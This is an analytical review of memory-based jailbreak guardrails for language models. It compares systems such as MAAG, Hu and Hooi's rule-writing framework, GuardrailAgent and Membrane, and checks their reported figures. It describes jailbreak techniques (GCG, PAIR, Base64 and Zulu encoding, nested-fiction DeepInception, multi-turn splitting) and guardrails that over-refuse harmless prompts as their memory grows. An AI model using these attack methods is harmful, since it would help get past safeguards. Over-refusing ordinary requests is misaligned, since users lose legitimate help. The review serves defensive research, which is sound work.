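A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. Llama2-7B, one of the models Leng and colleagues used, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state can include information from all the tokens before it, so the last token's state can serve as a rough summary of the whole prompt.

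Hidden states are useful for detecting jailbreaks because they can indicate that a prompt is harmful even when the model complies with it. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that small classifiers could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with up to 99% accuracy, using hidden states from the model's middle layers before it generated any text. Those hidden states still distinguished harmful prompts when the model went on to comply.

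Unlike those classifiers, a memory of hidden states needs no training, because the guardrail can add a new attack to it by storing one more list of numbers.

MAAG compares hidden states from a single layer, so the choice of layer matters. Mohammad reports in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* that early layers mostly reflect a prompt's form, while its intent becomes clear in later layers. A memory built from an early layer might therefore match prompts by form rather than intent. In harmful prompts, the signal of harm in the last token's state rises steadily from layer to layer, while in harmless prompts it stays flat or fluctuates. Mohammad finds that this pattern across layers is more informative than any single layer.

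### Finding the nearest stored prompts

The usual measure of how alike two hidden states are is cosine similarity. For a new prompt's state q and a stored state m, it is

cos(q, m) = (q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + qₙmₙ) ÷ (|q| × |m|)

where |q| is the length of q, √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²), and |m| is the length of m. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

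MAAG stores one bank of hidden states from attacks and another from harmless prompts. To classify a new prompt, it finds the K states in each bank most similar to the prompt's own and labels the prompt according to which group it resembles more.

| Stored state | Bank | Similarity to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | Attacks | 0.96 |
| (0, 1) | Attacks | 0.80 |
| (5, 12) | Harmless | 0.97 |
| (1, 0) | Harmless | 0.60 |

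If the guardrail compares averages, the attacks score 0.88 and the harmless prompts about 0.78, so the guardrail labels the prompt a jailbreak. With K set to 1, it would compare only the nearest state in each bank. The harmless state would score 0.97 and the attack 0.96, so the guardrail would label the prompt harmless. When a prompt lies between the two groups, the verdict can depend on K, which is unrelated to what the user wants.

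The harmless bank helps to prevent false positives. *Membrane* criticises memory-based guardrails for refusing harmless prompts that resemble stored attacks, and a guardrail that stored only attacks would be especially prone to this. MAAG has a better match for such a prompt if it has also stored harmless prompts in the same wrapper. Otherwise, the harmless prompt in which librarians argue about opening hours may still most closely match the attack in which they argue about the murderer.

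A lookup like this can be a guardrail by itself. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) compares hidden states at several layers using a bank of only 50 safe and unsafe prompts, and combines the result with a separate measure of similarity in meaning. *Alert* (2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of jailbreaks and amplifies the existing differences between jailbreaks and harmless prompts inside the model. MAAG is distinctive because agents check the lookup, and the memory grows as they do so.

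### From lookup to long-term memory

In one of Leng and colleagues' examples, a user asks for propaganda in favour of a Russian invasion of Ukraine and adds a string of near-gibberish meant to get past the model's refusal training. MAAG handles the prompt in three stages:

1. **Memory check.** An open model reads the prompt, and MAAG compares the resulting hidden state with its two banks. It labels the prompt a jailbreak.
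2. **Simulation and reflection.** A simulation agent answers the prompt where the user can't see the result, and in this case it writes the propaganda. A reflection agent then reads the prompt and the answer, and decides whether the memory check was right. It can ask for another attempt, but here it confirms the label, and MAAG tells the protected model to refuse.
3. **Memory update.** MAAG puts the hidden state and the simulated answer in short-term memory, which the memory check doesn't search. It moves them to long-term memory only if they represent a new kind of attack or a particularly good example.

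In the second stage, an agent judges an answer, as in AutoDefense. AutoDefense judges the protected model's own answer, but MAAG judges a simulated one, which GPT-4o-mini writes in Leng and colleagues' experiments. A wrapper that works on the protected model may fail on GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini refuses, that is a useful warning, but if it misinterprets the prompt and writes something harmless, the reflection agent has little basis for flagging the prompt.

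Short-term memory keeps an unchecked verdict from influencing the next one. However, the agents that judge a prompt also label it for long-term memory, with no human review. A mistaken label can therefore affect verdicts on later prompts, even if no attacker poisons the memory.

### Results on six attacks

Leng and colleagues tested MAAG with five open models supplying the hidden states. They generated 850 prompts for each of six attacks:

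- GCG adds a string of near-gibberish found by automated search.
- AutoDAN automatically generates and refines jailbreak prompts.
- PAIR has one language model write deceptive role-play prompts for another.
- DrAttack splits the request into pieces.
- Base64 encodes the request as a string of letters, digits and symbols.
- Zulu translates the request into Zulu.

Of the original questions, 520 came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The paper attributes the other 330 to PHTest, the set of requests that only look harmful. This is probably a mistake, because the paper's table of datasets lists 330 harmful prompts under HEx-PHI.

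The table shows the share of attacks that MAAG detected. The last two columns give the average reported in the paper and the plain average of the six rates.

| Model supplying hidden states | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DrAttack | Base64 | Zulu | Average in paper | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
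| Vicuna-13B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The paper's averages, from 0.74 to 0.94, are higher because they seem to combine accuracy and F1 scores. For Llama2-7B, the six accuracies average 0.695 and the six F1 scores average 0.785. The mean of those two averages is 0.74, which matches the paper's figure. The same calculation, truncated to two decimal places, matches the paper's figures for the other four models.

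The F1 scores add no information here. If a guardrail has no false positives, its F1 score follows directly from R, the share of attacks it detects:

F1 = 2R ÷ (1 + R)

For Base64 on Llama2-7B, this formula gives 1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75, as reported, and all thirty of MAAG's F1 scores fit it to within rounding. Either MAAG never blocked a harmless prompt in this test or, more likely, the test contained only attacks. If it contained only attacks, a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 1.00 in every column.

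The abstract of the paper's first version claims 98% detection accuracy, which is higher than any of the five averages. Across all thirty combinations of model and attack, MAAG detected 83%. Its average on GCG alone was 98%, but the match with the abstract may be a coincidence.

MAAG still did better overall than the strongest of the five baselines, Llama Guard, which detected 61% of the same attacks. The comparisons with Self-Examination and GradSafe are less informative. Neither detected any of the attacks in the Vicuna-13B tests, possibly because their settings didn't suit that model.

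A baseline beat MAAG in eight of the thirty combinations. GradSafe caught 99% of DrAttack prompts on Llama2-7B, against MAAG's 65%, and Llama Guard caught more Zulu attacks than MAAG did with three of the five models. The filter for improbable text caught 95% of Base64 attacks with every model Leng and colleagues used. It doesn't check for harm, so it would presumably block a harmless Base64 message just as readily. Without harmless prompts in the same wrappers, the test can't show whether MAAG does this too.

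Detection in the Zulu tests also depended heavily on which model supplied the hidden states. It ranged from 19% with Vicuna-7B and Llama2-7B to 92% with Mistral-7B, even though GPT-4o-mini ran the agents in every case. The attack prompts may have differed somewhat between models, but a more likely reason is that some models' hidden states separate harmful from harmless Zulu much better than others.

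Leng and colleagues test harmless prompts separately on three datasets and describe false positives as negligible. They also report that MAAG was about 85% accurate on previously unseen jailbreaks, while static detectors missed more than 20% of them. They call this a large advantage, but if "more than 20%" means about 25%, the difference is about ten points. The dataset used for this comparison seems to contain 2,100 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, so a guardrail that blocked everything would be about 91% accurate.

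### When the memory and the agents disagree

Leng and colleagues tested what each stage contributes by removing the memory check in one version and the agents in another. They used Llama2-7B for the hidden states and GPT-4o-mini for the agents.

| Attack | Memory check only | Agents only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| AutoDAN | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
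| DrAttack | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Base64 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Zulu | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Removing the memory check from MAAG lowered detection of four types of attack, most of all PAIR, where it fell from 76% to 57%. Detection of DrAttack and Base64 improved, and the average was slightly higher than the full system's, although Leng and colleagues write that removing the check lowered accuracy "across the board". Over all 5,100 attacks, MAAG caught about 68 fewer with the memory check than without it.

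If either stage could block a prompt by itself, the full system would catch at least as many attacks as the better of the two. It did so for GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and Zulu, but for Base64 it caught only 60% of attacks, while the agents alone caught 88%. Assuming the agents behaved the same way in both versions, adding the memory check caused the system to miss at least 238 of the 850 Base64 attacks (28%).

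The paper does not explain this result. One possible reason, inferred from the design, is that a wrong match misled the reflection agent. On its own, the memory check recognised none of the Base64 attacks, so it must have labelled them all harmless. In the full system, the reflection agent checks whether the memory check was right, so it starts with a "harmless" verdict as well as the prompt. If the simulated answer only decodes the text or gets its meaning wrong, the agent may find no reason to overturn that verdict.

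The memory update could make the problem worse. If the agents accept a Base64 attack as harmless and MAAG moves it to long-term memory, the next Base64 attack will have an even closer match in the harmless bank. This too is an inference, and confirming it would require a record of each verdict and each stored state.

The same mechanism can help when the memory is right. PAIR's role-play prompts got past the agents more often than they got past the memory check, so a warning from memory could lead a reflection agent to re-examine a plausible story.

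Letting either stage block a prompt should preserve the agents' success on Base64, but it would also combine the two stages' false positives. The memory check may be worth having because it stops the agents from blocking harmless prompts, but a removal test would need to include harmless prompts to show this.

Changing the model behind the agents made a larger difference than adding the memory check. Without the memory check, agents running on GPT-4 detected 78% of the attacks on average, compared with 71% for GPT-4o-mini and 61% for GPT-3.5. Leng and colleagues don't report results for the full system with GPT-4, so it isn't clear whether the memory check would help or hinder a stronger model.

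### Ten rounds of practice

The memory might still be valuable if it improved with use. Leng and colleagues ran MAAG repeatedly on XSTest, JailbreakBench and a set of jailbreaks collected from real use, updating its memory after each round and measuring its performance after 1, 5 and 10 rounds. Accuracy rose considerably by the fifth round and had nearly levelled off by the tenth. Without the memory updates, it barely changed.

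As with AGrail and with Hu and Hooi's system, the improvement came from the memory, without any change in coordination.

It is less clear whether the memory generalises to new prompts. Leng and colleagues describe the test as repeated attempts and don't mention keeping any wrapper out of the earlier rounds. If the same prompt came back, its hidden state would be identical to the one in memory, with a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so recognising it would require no generalisation. The datasets also contain harmless prompts, so some of the gain may come from recognising those when they return.

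XSTest consists of short, plainly worded questions, so it is a poor test of new wrappers. The result is good evidence that MAAG recognises attacks like the ones it has stored, but it does little to show that MAAG also recognises attacks in unfamiliar wrappers.

In the removal test, the memory check alone caught 95% of AutoDAN attacks but only 3% of attacks in Zulu and none in Base64. Zulu and Base64 are so distinctive that even a few stored examples should make such attacks easy to recognise, which suggests that the memory contained very few or none. If so, the stored examples of other attacks did not help detect these two types.

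An experimenter could test transfer directly by filling the memory with five of the six attacks and trying the sixth. The test would also need harmless requests in the sixth attack's wrapper, because otherwise a memory that classified every unusual input as an attack would appear to transfer perfectly.

### The price of a second opinion

Searching stored hidden states is fast, but MAAG also needs at least two language model calls for simulation and reflection. Leng and colleagues list MAAG's "cost" as 2.94 and its throughput as 0.34. These are probably seconds per prompt and prompts per second, since each is 1 divided by the other. If so, MAAG took 2.94 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.75 for Llama Guard, 1.29 for GradSafe, 2.12 for Self-Examination and 5.04 for PARDEN. But in the text they say MAAG adds around 10 seconds per query.

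Leng and colleagues argue that the delay is reasonable because MAAG avoids the expense of retraining. Whether it is reasonable depends on how often an operator would otherwise retrain and how many prompts arrive in between. At 3 seconds per prompt, one copy of the guardrail would take about 35 days to check a million prompts one at a time.

An operator who replaces the model that reads the prompts has to recompute every stored state, because one model's hidden states can't be compared with another's. MAAG stores these states instead of the prompts' text, so an operator who hadn't kept the text elsewhere would have to start the memory over. A person also can't tell from a state's 4,096 numbers why a new prompt matched it, although the simulated answer stored with it gives some idea of what the earlier prompt was about.

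### The newest version

The newest version of the paper, *From static to adaptive*, renames the system the Immune Memory Adaptive Guard (IMAG). Its abstract gives an average detection accuracy of 94%, down from 98% in the first version. In the first version's results, only Mistral-7B had an average as high as 98%.

The abstract also differs in its criticism, which is that existing detectors that use a model's internal signals are static and adapt poorly as attacks change. It doesn't mention static coordination. This criticism better matches what the experiments tested, because freezing the memory left MAAG's coordination unchanged.

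In the original MAAG, the memory is the only one of the five parts that changes in use. The newest version may route inputs slightly more flexibly. According to its abstract, the memory intercepts known attacks, while the simulation handles ambiguous, unknown prompts. If a clear match ends the check, the first attack in an unfamiliar wrapper goes to the agents, but later attacks in the same wrapper may not have to. The growing memory would then change the route an input takes, even though the designer's routing rule stayed the same.

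Ending the check early would let the guardrail block known attacks with much less computation, but a wrong match would be harder to correct. If a harmless Zulu message closely resembled a stored attack, the guardrail would block it before the agents analyzed it.

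## Memory of past attacks stored as written rules

Hu and Hooi's framework also stores past attacks, but as sentences instead of hidden states. A person can read, correct or delete a rule, and an operator who changes the underlying model can keep the rules. Each rule describes the wrapper around a harmful request but not the request itself, so a rule learned from one breach should also cover other requests in the same wrapper.

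### From breach to rule

One of Hu and Hooi's examples uses DeepInception, the attack that wraps a request in layers of fiction. The user asks for a science-fiction story whose characters each write a story of their own, down to a fifth layer. In every layer, some characters suggest a step towards breaking into a computer system. The framework handles the prompt as follows:

1. A labelling agent names the wrapper. It can reuse a label from the memory, choose "other" if none fits, or choose "benign" if it sees no wrapper. This wrapper is new, so the label is "other".
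2. The same agent retrieves at most two rules. It looks for rules with the same label, then for rules about similar wrappers, and finally for rules that share keywords with the prompt. Here it finds none.
3. A policy agent reads the retrieved rules and decides whether to answer, refuse softly or refuse outright. Without any rules, the framework answers.
4. The protected model writes its answer, with the policy added to its instructions. Here it complies with the request.
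5. A reflection agent scores the answer for harm from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as a breach.
6. After a breach, the reflection agent writes a rule and gives it a label, unless the input's label was "benign".

Every rule has the form

[label] If the request uses P, then D

where P describes the wrapper and D says what to refuse. In the example, the label is "roleplay-nested-persona", and the rule tells the model to refuse step-by-step content if a request uses layered role-play to get harmful instructions. When a later prompt uses the same layered story to ask about weapons, the framework finds this rule and refuses.

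If Rₜ is the memory when input t arrives, the update rule is

- Rₜ₊₁ = U(Rₜ, new rule) after a breach by an input not labelled "benign"
- Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ otherwise

U discards a new rule that repeats an old one, and keeps at most four rules per label.

The framework stores a new rule without first testing it on the attack that prompted it. *SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does run this test, and if the rule still gives the wrong verdict, it revises the rule and tries again, up to a set number of times. SafetyMem learns in advance, from 858 past attacks and 300 harmless prompts. It cut the average attack success rate on LLaMA3-8B from 22.85% to 0.02%, but Intention Analysis, which has no memory, cut it to 0.23%.

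Hu and Hooi's framework also gives the user the answer even when the reflection agent scores it as harmful. The score only helps protect later users. AutoDefense, which checks each answer before the user sees it, can withhold a harmful answer the first time.

Hu and Hooi don't test the alternative of blocking every answer that scores 7 or more. This would need no memory, and it would stop the first breach in a new wrapper whenever the reflection agent recognised the harm. The memory may still be useful, because it lets the framework score answers after users have received them, without making them wait. But without this comparison, it isn't clear how much of the protection requires a memory.

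### One attack family at a time

For the main test, Hu and Hooi took requests from AdvBench, a set of 520, and put them into four kinds of wrapper. They streamed each attack family separately, starting with an empty memory. Breaches before the framework had learned a rule counted towards its attack success rate (ASR).

The table gives the ASR on Qwen2.5-7B according to the judge model. FlipAttack disguises a request by reversing text. The AegisLLM figures come from a separate comparison in the same paper.

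| Attack | No defence | AutoDefense | AegisLLM | Hu and Hooi's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6% | 8.3% | 1% | 3.5% |
| CodeChameleon | 57.0% | 18.3% | 4% | 1.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0% | 10.2% | 2% | 1.1% |
| FlipAttack | 30.4% | 18.0% | 1% | 0.4% |

If the CodeChameleon stream contained all 520 requests, about 296 attacks succeeded without a defence, 95 with AutoDefense and 7 with the framework. Hu and Hooi don't name the model that ran AutoDefense's agents. This weakens the comparison, because changing that model in the 2024 test moved AutoDefense's ASR from about 3% to 26%.

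The framework did even better on Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, where DeepInception's ASR fell from 25.7% to 0.1%. One success in 520 requests would be 0.19%, so at most one attack can have succeeded if the stream contained all 520. The framework seems to have needed only that one failure to learn to block the remaining attacks.

This is less impressive given how repetitive the prompts are. The two DeepInception examples that Hu and Hooi print differ only in the harmful request, so a filter for the phrase "super evil doctor" would have caught both. ReNeLLM is a better test because it also rewords each request, and the framework still cut its ASR to 1.1%. But ReNeLLM nests its requests in only a few kinds of task, such as completing code or filling in a table, so its wrappers soon repeat as well. These streams therefore mainly test how the framework handles repetition, where learning from failures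 helps most.

Learning was less reliable on the smaller models. DeepInception's 3.5% success rate on Qwen2.5-7B would mean about 18 breaches, even though its wrapper hardly changed. One possible reason is that the labelling agent sometimes mistook the story for ordinary fiction and chose "benign", which would have prevented the framework from applying or learning a rule.

### A rival without a memory

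AegisLLM, which Cai and colleagues tune before use, stores nothing between interactions. Yet its attack success rate (ASR) averaged 2.0% over the four attack families, compared with 1.6% for Hu and Hooi's framework. AegisLLM did better on DeepInception and worse on the other three.

Hu and Hooi acknowledge that AegisLLM does well on single requests, but argue that their framework has the advantage of carrying knowledge from one interaction to the next. It does, but the results give little sign that a guardrail needs this knowledge to stop these attacks. A test in which AegisLLM kept failing against the same wrapper while their framework learned to stop it would be much better evidence that the memory helps.

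The small differences between the two systems may not be meaningful. The separate comparison that includes AegisLLM also tests in-context defence, which shows the model examples of refusals. With this defence, ReNeLLM's ASR was 43%, higher than the 27.0% with no defence in the main test. Either the examples made the model easier to jailbreak, or the two sets of results are not fully comparable.

### What the agents add, and what they cost

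Hu and Hooi also tested the framework with parts removed, against CodeChameleon on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. One version put every stored rule in the prompt instead of selecting up to two. Another supplied the selected rules only as reminders, without a decision from the policy agent. Both changes raised the attack success rate substantially, as did freezing the memory.

The results without the policy agent's decision give some support to separate roles. The protected model could read a rule against the wrapper and still comply, and it refused more reliably when another agent had already decided it should. But Hu and Hooi didn't test a single agent that made the decision and then wrote the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the decision has to come from a separate agent.

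The benefit of selecting rules is harder to explain, because all the attacks came from one family and most of the stored rules should have been relevant. Hu and Hooi suggest that a full list doesn't make clear to the model which rule applies. They also found that retrieving one rule worked about as well as retrieving two, as one would expect when a stream contains only one kind of attack.

Once the memory has settled, the framework makes 3.07 times as many model calls as an unprotected model and takes 1.43 times as long. The delay is probably modest because the labelling and policy agents each write only one line. If Hu and Hooi measured the delay on attacks, short refusals would also have shortened it, since the framework limits outright refusals to 80 words.

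In the published procedure, the framework keeps learning by having the reflection agent judge every answer. But labelling, policy and the answer take one call each, which leaves almost none of the reported calls for that agent. Either the count leaves out most of the judging, or the framework rarely judges answers once its memory has settled. An operator who skipped the judging would save a call but might miss the next new wrapper.

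### More rules, more refusals

In Hu and Hooi's tests, over-refusal increased as the memory grew, although the paper's abstract says it does not. They tested the framework on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that look harmful. With an empty memory, it refused 9 of them (3.6%), the same as the unprotected model. After it had learned from all four attack families, it refused 24 (9.6%).

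Hu and Hooi attribute the extra refusals to the labelling agent, which mislabelled phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks, and say that the growth of the memory is not the cause. But the extra refusals needed a stored rule as well as a wrong label, so wrong labels did no harm while the memory was empty. As the memory grows, a wrong label can match more rules, especially since the framework falls back on similar wrappers and shared keywords when no label fits.

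XSTest also leaves out the harmless prompts most likely to be wrongly refused, which are those in wrappers that the memory has learned to recognise. The labelling agent labels prompts by their wrapper and ignores the topic. It should therefore give the same label to the prompt in which librarians argue about opening hours and the one in which they argue about the murderer, and only the policy agent can then tell the two apart. Hu and Hooi report that accuracy on general-knowledge and maths questions stayed within about two points of the unprotected model's, but those questions also had no wrappers.

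*Membrane* proposes a memory in which each record contains conditions for blocking a request and conditions for allowing a similar, harmless one. For example, a record about persuasive requests for weapons blocks requests for operational detail that are framed as fiction or research, but allows a request to brainstorm safety protocols.

Removing these paired conditions from Membrane raised refusals of harmless tasks on AgentHarm from 6.3% to 20.5%. The attack success rate fell from 25.9% to 19.4%, so the guardrail had become stricter on both harmful and harmless tasks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for chatbots, removing the conditions raised refusals only from 3.5% to 5.8%. The paired conditions clearly help a guardrail for agents that use tools, but the evidence that they help in a chatbot is weaker.

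### GuardrailAgent's three collections

GuardrailAgent, which checks both the user's input and the model's answer, combines written descriptions of attacks with examples. Its memory has three parts:

- **Prompts:** about 2,400 prompts from public collections of jailbreaks
- **Materials:** summaries of 30 research papers, each describing how an attack works
- **Responses:** about 900 answers from models that attackers had jailbroken

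An input agent first compares the user's prompt with the stored prompts and blocks it if it closely resembles the three nearest ones. Otherwise, the agent checks whether the prompt fits any strategy described in the summaries. If the prompt passes, the protected model answers it, and an output agent compares the answer with the stored responses.

At intervals the operator chooses, a program searches for new datasets and papers and adds their contents to the memory. GuardrailAgent also stores attack prompts that the input agent misses and the output agent catches. Unlike Hu and Hooi's framework, GuardrailAgent blocks the answer it learns from.

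Nobody reviews the datasets that the program collects. It ranks them by likes and downloads, but popular datasets can still contain mistakes. GuardrailAgent wrongly blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. One blocked prompt was a request for a debugging exercise for interns, which matched a stored prompt telling a chatbot to act as a "Coding Mentor". Another was a request for a one-day tour of Rome, which matched a stored request for a travel itinerary. Judging from the excerpts in *GuardrailAgent*, both stored prompts were also harmless, so their labels in the public collection were probably wrong.

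GuardrailAgent's overall detection rate of 93.9% comes from attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak safety training. Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0% of the same attacks. But the developers didn't deliberately keep any attack family out of the memory, and most of the attacks in the test were already there in some form:

| Attack | Detected | What the memory already contained |
|---|---|---|
| AIM and DevMode, two role-play prompts | 100% each | Prompts from the collection that the paper cites for both |
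| AutoDAN | 100% | A summary of the attack |
| GPTFuzz, which alters existing prompts | 100% | Nothing listed |
| Base64 with a forced opening | 99.4% | A summary of the paper behind it |
| GCG | 93.8% | Prompts and a summary |
| WildJailbreak, prompts from real users | 87.5% | Nothing listed |
| TAP | 78.1% | A summary of the attack |
| PAIR | 75.6% | Prompts and a summary |

GPTFuzz and WildJailbreak come closest to unfamiliar attacks, and GuardrailAgent did well on both. However, the memory also contains many jailbreaks written by real users, which may resemble those in WildJailbreak. The two lowest rates were for PAIR and TAP, which the memory did cover. Both use a language model to keep revising a prompt for a particular request, so their prompts vary much more in wording than a fixed role-play prompt does.

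The detection rate also includes attacks that would have failed anyway. Among the attacks that got a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent stopped 88.5%, compared with 64.8% for Llama Guard 4 and 47.3% for AutoDefense. But its input check adds 6.8 seconds on average and its output check another 3.6, mostly because the agents call a commercial model.

### Learning from its own misses

In a test of how much GuardrailAgent learns in use, the input agent started with an empty memory that grew only through feedback from the output agent. On a mixture of more than 1,400 attacks, the input agent's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks.

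This mixture is a harder test than a stream from one attack family because the agent has to learn several wrappers at once. But the same families keep returning, so it still tests the agent on repeated kinds of attack. In separate tests of each family, detection of AIM, DevMode, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz came close to 100% after a few examples, while detection of PAIR and TAP improved much less.

The output agent limits how quickly GuardrailAgent can learn, because it caught only 15.9% of the attacks that got past the input agent and produced a harmful answer. GuardrailAgent could learn from those attacks but not from the rest, which reached the user and outnumbered them about five to one (84.1 ÷ 15.9 ≈ 5.3). An attack whose answers don't resemble the stored responses could keep succeeding without being recorded.

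The external updates don't have this problem, because they can add an attack before anyone has tried it on the protected model. The developers added the collected prompts and papers in 30 stages. GuardrailAgent matched the other defences after one or two stages, but the developers measured progress on the same attacks throughout. A better test would use only attacks published after the latest addition to the memory.

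### Which parts change in use

GuardrailAgent, Membrane and Hu and Hooi's framework all adapt, but chiefly through memory:

| Part | Hu and Hooi's framework | GuardrailAgent | Membrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Route | Fixed, with extra searches if no label matches | Fixed rule that ends the check when an agent flags the input | Fixed |
| Instructions | Matching rules become instructions for the protected model | Fixed, but agents consult stored records | Fixed, but the guard consults stored records |
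| Memory | Gains and revises rules | Gains prompts, summaries and responses | Gains, revises and deletes records |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

A growing memory can still reduce the number of steps an input goes through. Once GuardrailAgent stores a prompt in its memory, it stops similar attacks at the first comparison.

### Withholding an attack from the memory

*Membrane* reports a stream test that comes closer to presenting a truly new attack. Its developers filled the memory with examples of five attacks, then streamed prompts from a sixth. Each harmful prompt had a harmless counterpart in the stream, and Membrane had to judge every prompt before learning from it. The developers held out each of the six attacks in turn on both HarmBench and AgentHarm, for twelve tests in all.

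The table shows five of them. "Frozen" means that Membrane had the same memory of five attacks but couldn't add to it. PAP is the attack that relies on persuasion.

| Test set and withheld attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, frozen | ASR, learning | Harmless refused, frozen | Harmless refused, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, PAIR | 91.9% | 17.2% | 16.4% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| HarmBench, PAP | 87.2% | 46.6% | 27.0% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
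| HarmBench, FlipAttack | 81.3% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| AgentHarm, PAP | 96.0% | 73.9% | 34.5% | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| AgentHarm, ReNeLLM | 99.4% | 31.2% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 13.0% |

Membrane stopped many new attacks even with its memory frozen. Updating the memory during use lowered the ASR further in all twelve tests, though hardly at all for PAIR on HarmBench. In that test, the memory already contained TAP, which works similarly, so PAIR may not have been very new.

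Refusals of harmless prompts rose in eleven of the twelve tests, even though Membrane learned from a harmless counterpart each time. This makes it harder to believe that a memory without counterparts could grow without increasing these refusals. In real use, an operator would also have to supply the counterparts, and the developers leave writing them during use to future work.

The figures for learning cover only the last part of each stream, so they omit most breaches that happened while Membrane was adapting. Hu and Hooi count breaches from the first prompt, which is fairer to users who meet a new attack early.

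*Membrane* also reports an experiment that filled the memory with a single attack and tested it on the others. The average F1 score on HarmBench, which here combines the share of attacks refused with the share of harmless prompts allowed, was 80.8 out of 100, compared with 92.8 when the memory and the test used the same attack. *Membrane* describes this as keeping 87% of the performance. But a related experiment suggests that the guard already scored about 61 with no memory. On that basis, the memory added about 32 points against a familiar attack and 20 against an unfamiliar one, so roughly 60% of its benefit carried over.

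Written rules may not be the best way to generalise from a few examples. *Rapid Response* (2024) compares several ways of adapting a guardrail to a new attack, including filters that match text patterns, examples added to a guard's prompt, and retraining the guard. Retraining generalised best to unfamiliar variants of the attack and had the smallest effect on refusals of harmless requests. Retraining takes longer than storing a written rule, so an operator could use written rules until the retrained guard is ready.

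### Ten months of jailbreaks in date order

All these streams are artificial, since an experimenter chose the attacks and their order. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) instead orders 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries by date, from February to December 2023. A detector was trained on the first month and then kept fixed. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

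The detector was then retrained every week using its own classifications as labels, so no person had to label anything after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%. Only the model weights changed, and the system had no separate agents or written memory.

The results give some support to tests like Hu and Hooi's, because they suggest that attackers reuse wrappers and change them gradually. They also suggest that a fixed detector can stay effective longer than many papers on adaptive guardrails imply, since this one still caught about 94% of jailbreaks at the end. But the dataset favours repetition. Piet and colleagues included only jailbreaks that work with many different requests, and drew some of them each day from a website in proportion to users' votes, so popular ones were bound to return.

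Retraining the detector on its own classifications fails when an attack is completely new. If the detector labels the attack harmless, the next version learns the same mistake.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a second method, active monitoring. When a suspicious prompt gets a harmful answer, the monitor separates the wrapper from the request and tries the wrapper on other questions known to be harmful. If the model answers those too, the monitor flags the wrapper as a jailbreak. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, which is worse than the retrained detector, but it found some GCG and AutoDAN attacks that the detector had missed.

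A framework that writes rules about wrappers could use the same check before storing a rule. If a layered story gets harmful answers to many questions, a rule against layered stories makes sense. If it works for only one question, the request itself may explain the success, and the rule would mostly block harmless fiction. The check would be less useful against PAIR and TAP, because they tailor each wrapper to its request, and a tailored wrapper may not work with other requests.

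## Following an attack across a conversation

The rules and records in the previous section help a guardrail when a later attack resembles an earlier one. An attacker can also spread one attack over several messages in a conversation. To catch that, a guardrail has to track the user's earlier requests and the model's answers.

### When every message looks harmless

Suppose again that developers have trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user asks which characters had a key to the library, then which of them left before midnight, and then which of the others is left-handed. Each is an ordinary question about the plot, but together the answers identify the murderer. A guardrail that checks each message alone has no reason to block any of them.

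Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this Conversational Risk Accumulation. Their definition has three conditions:

- The conversation as a whole breaks the policy.
- Every turn, scored alone, stays below the threshold for blocking.
- A score that also takes earlier turns into account does reach a threshold.

Besides splitting a request into pieces, a user might gradually move the topic towards something harmful, or keep reframing a refused request until the model complies.

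The guardrail also has to decide when to step in. *TRACE* (2026) presents a scale for rating whole conversations. One level is for conversations that are clearly heading towards harm, even though a helpful reply to the latest message would still be harmless. A guardrail that blocks at this level stops attacks early, but it relies on a prediction of what the user will ask next.

In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a guardrail that follows the conversation with two defences that they applied to each message separately. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the over-refusal rate on XSTest in the last column. X-Teaming and Tempest are automated multi-turn attacks.

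| Defence | ASR, X-Teaming | ASR, Tempest | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| ProAct, on each message | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| SAGE, on each message | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |

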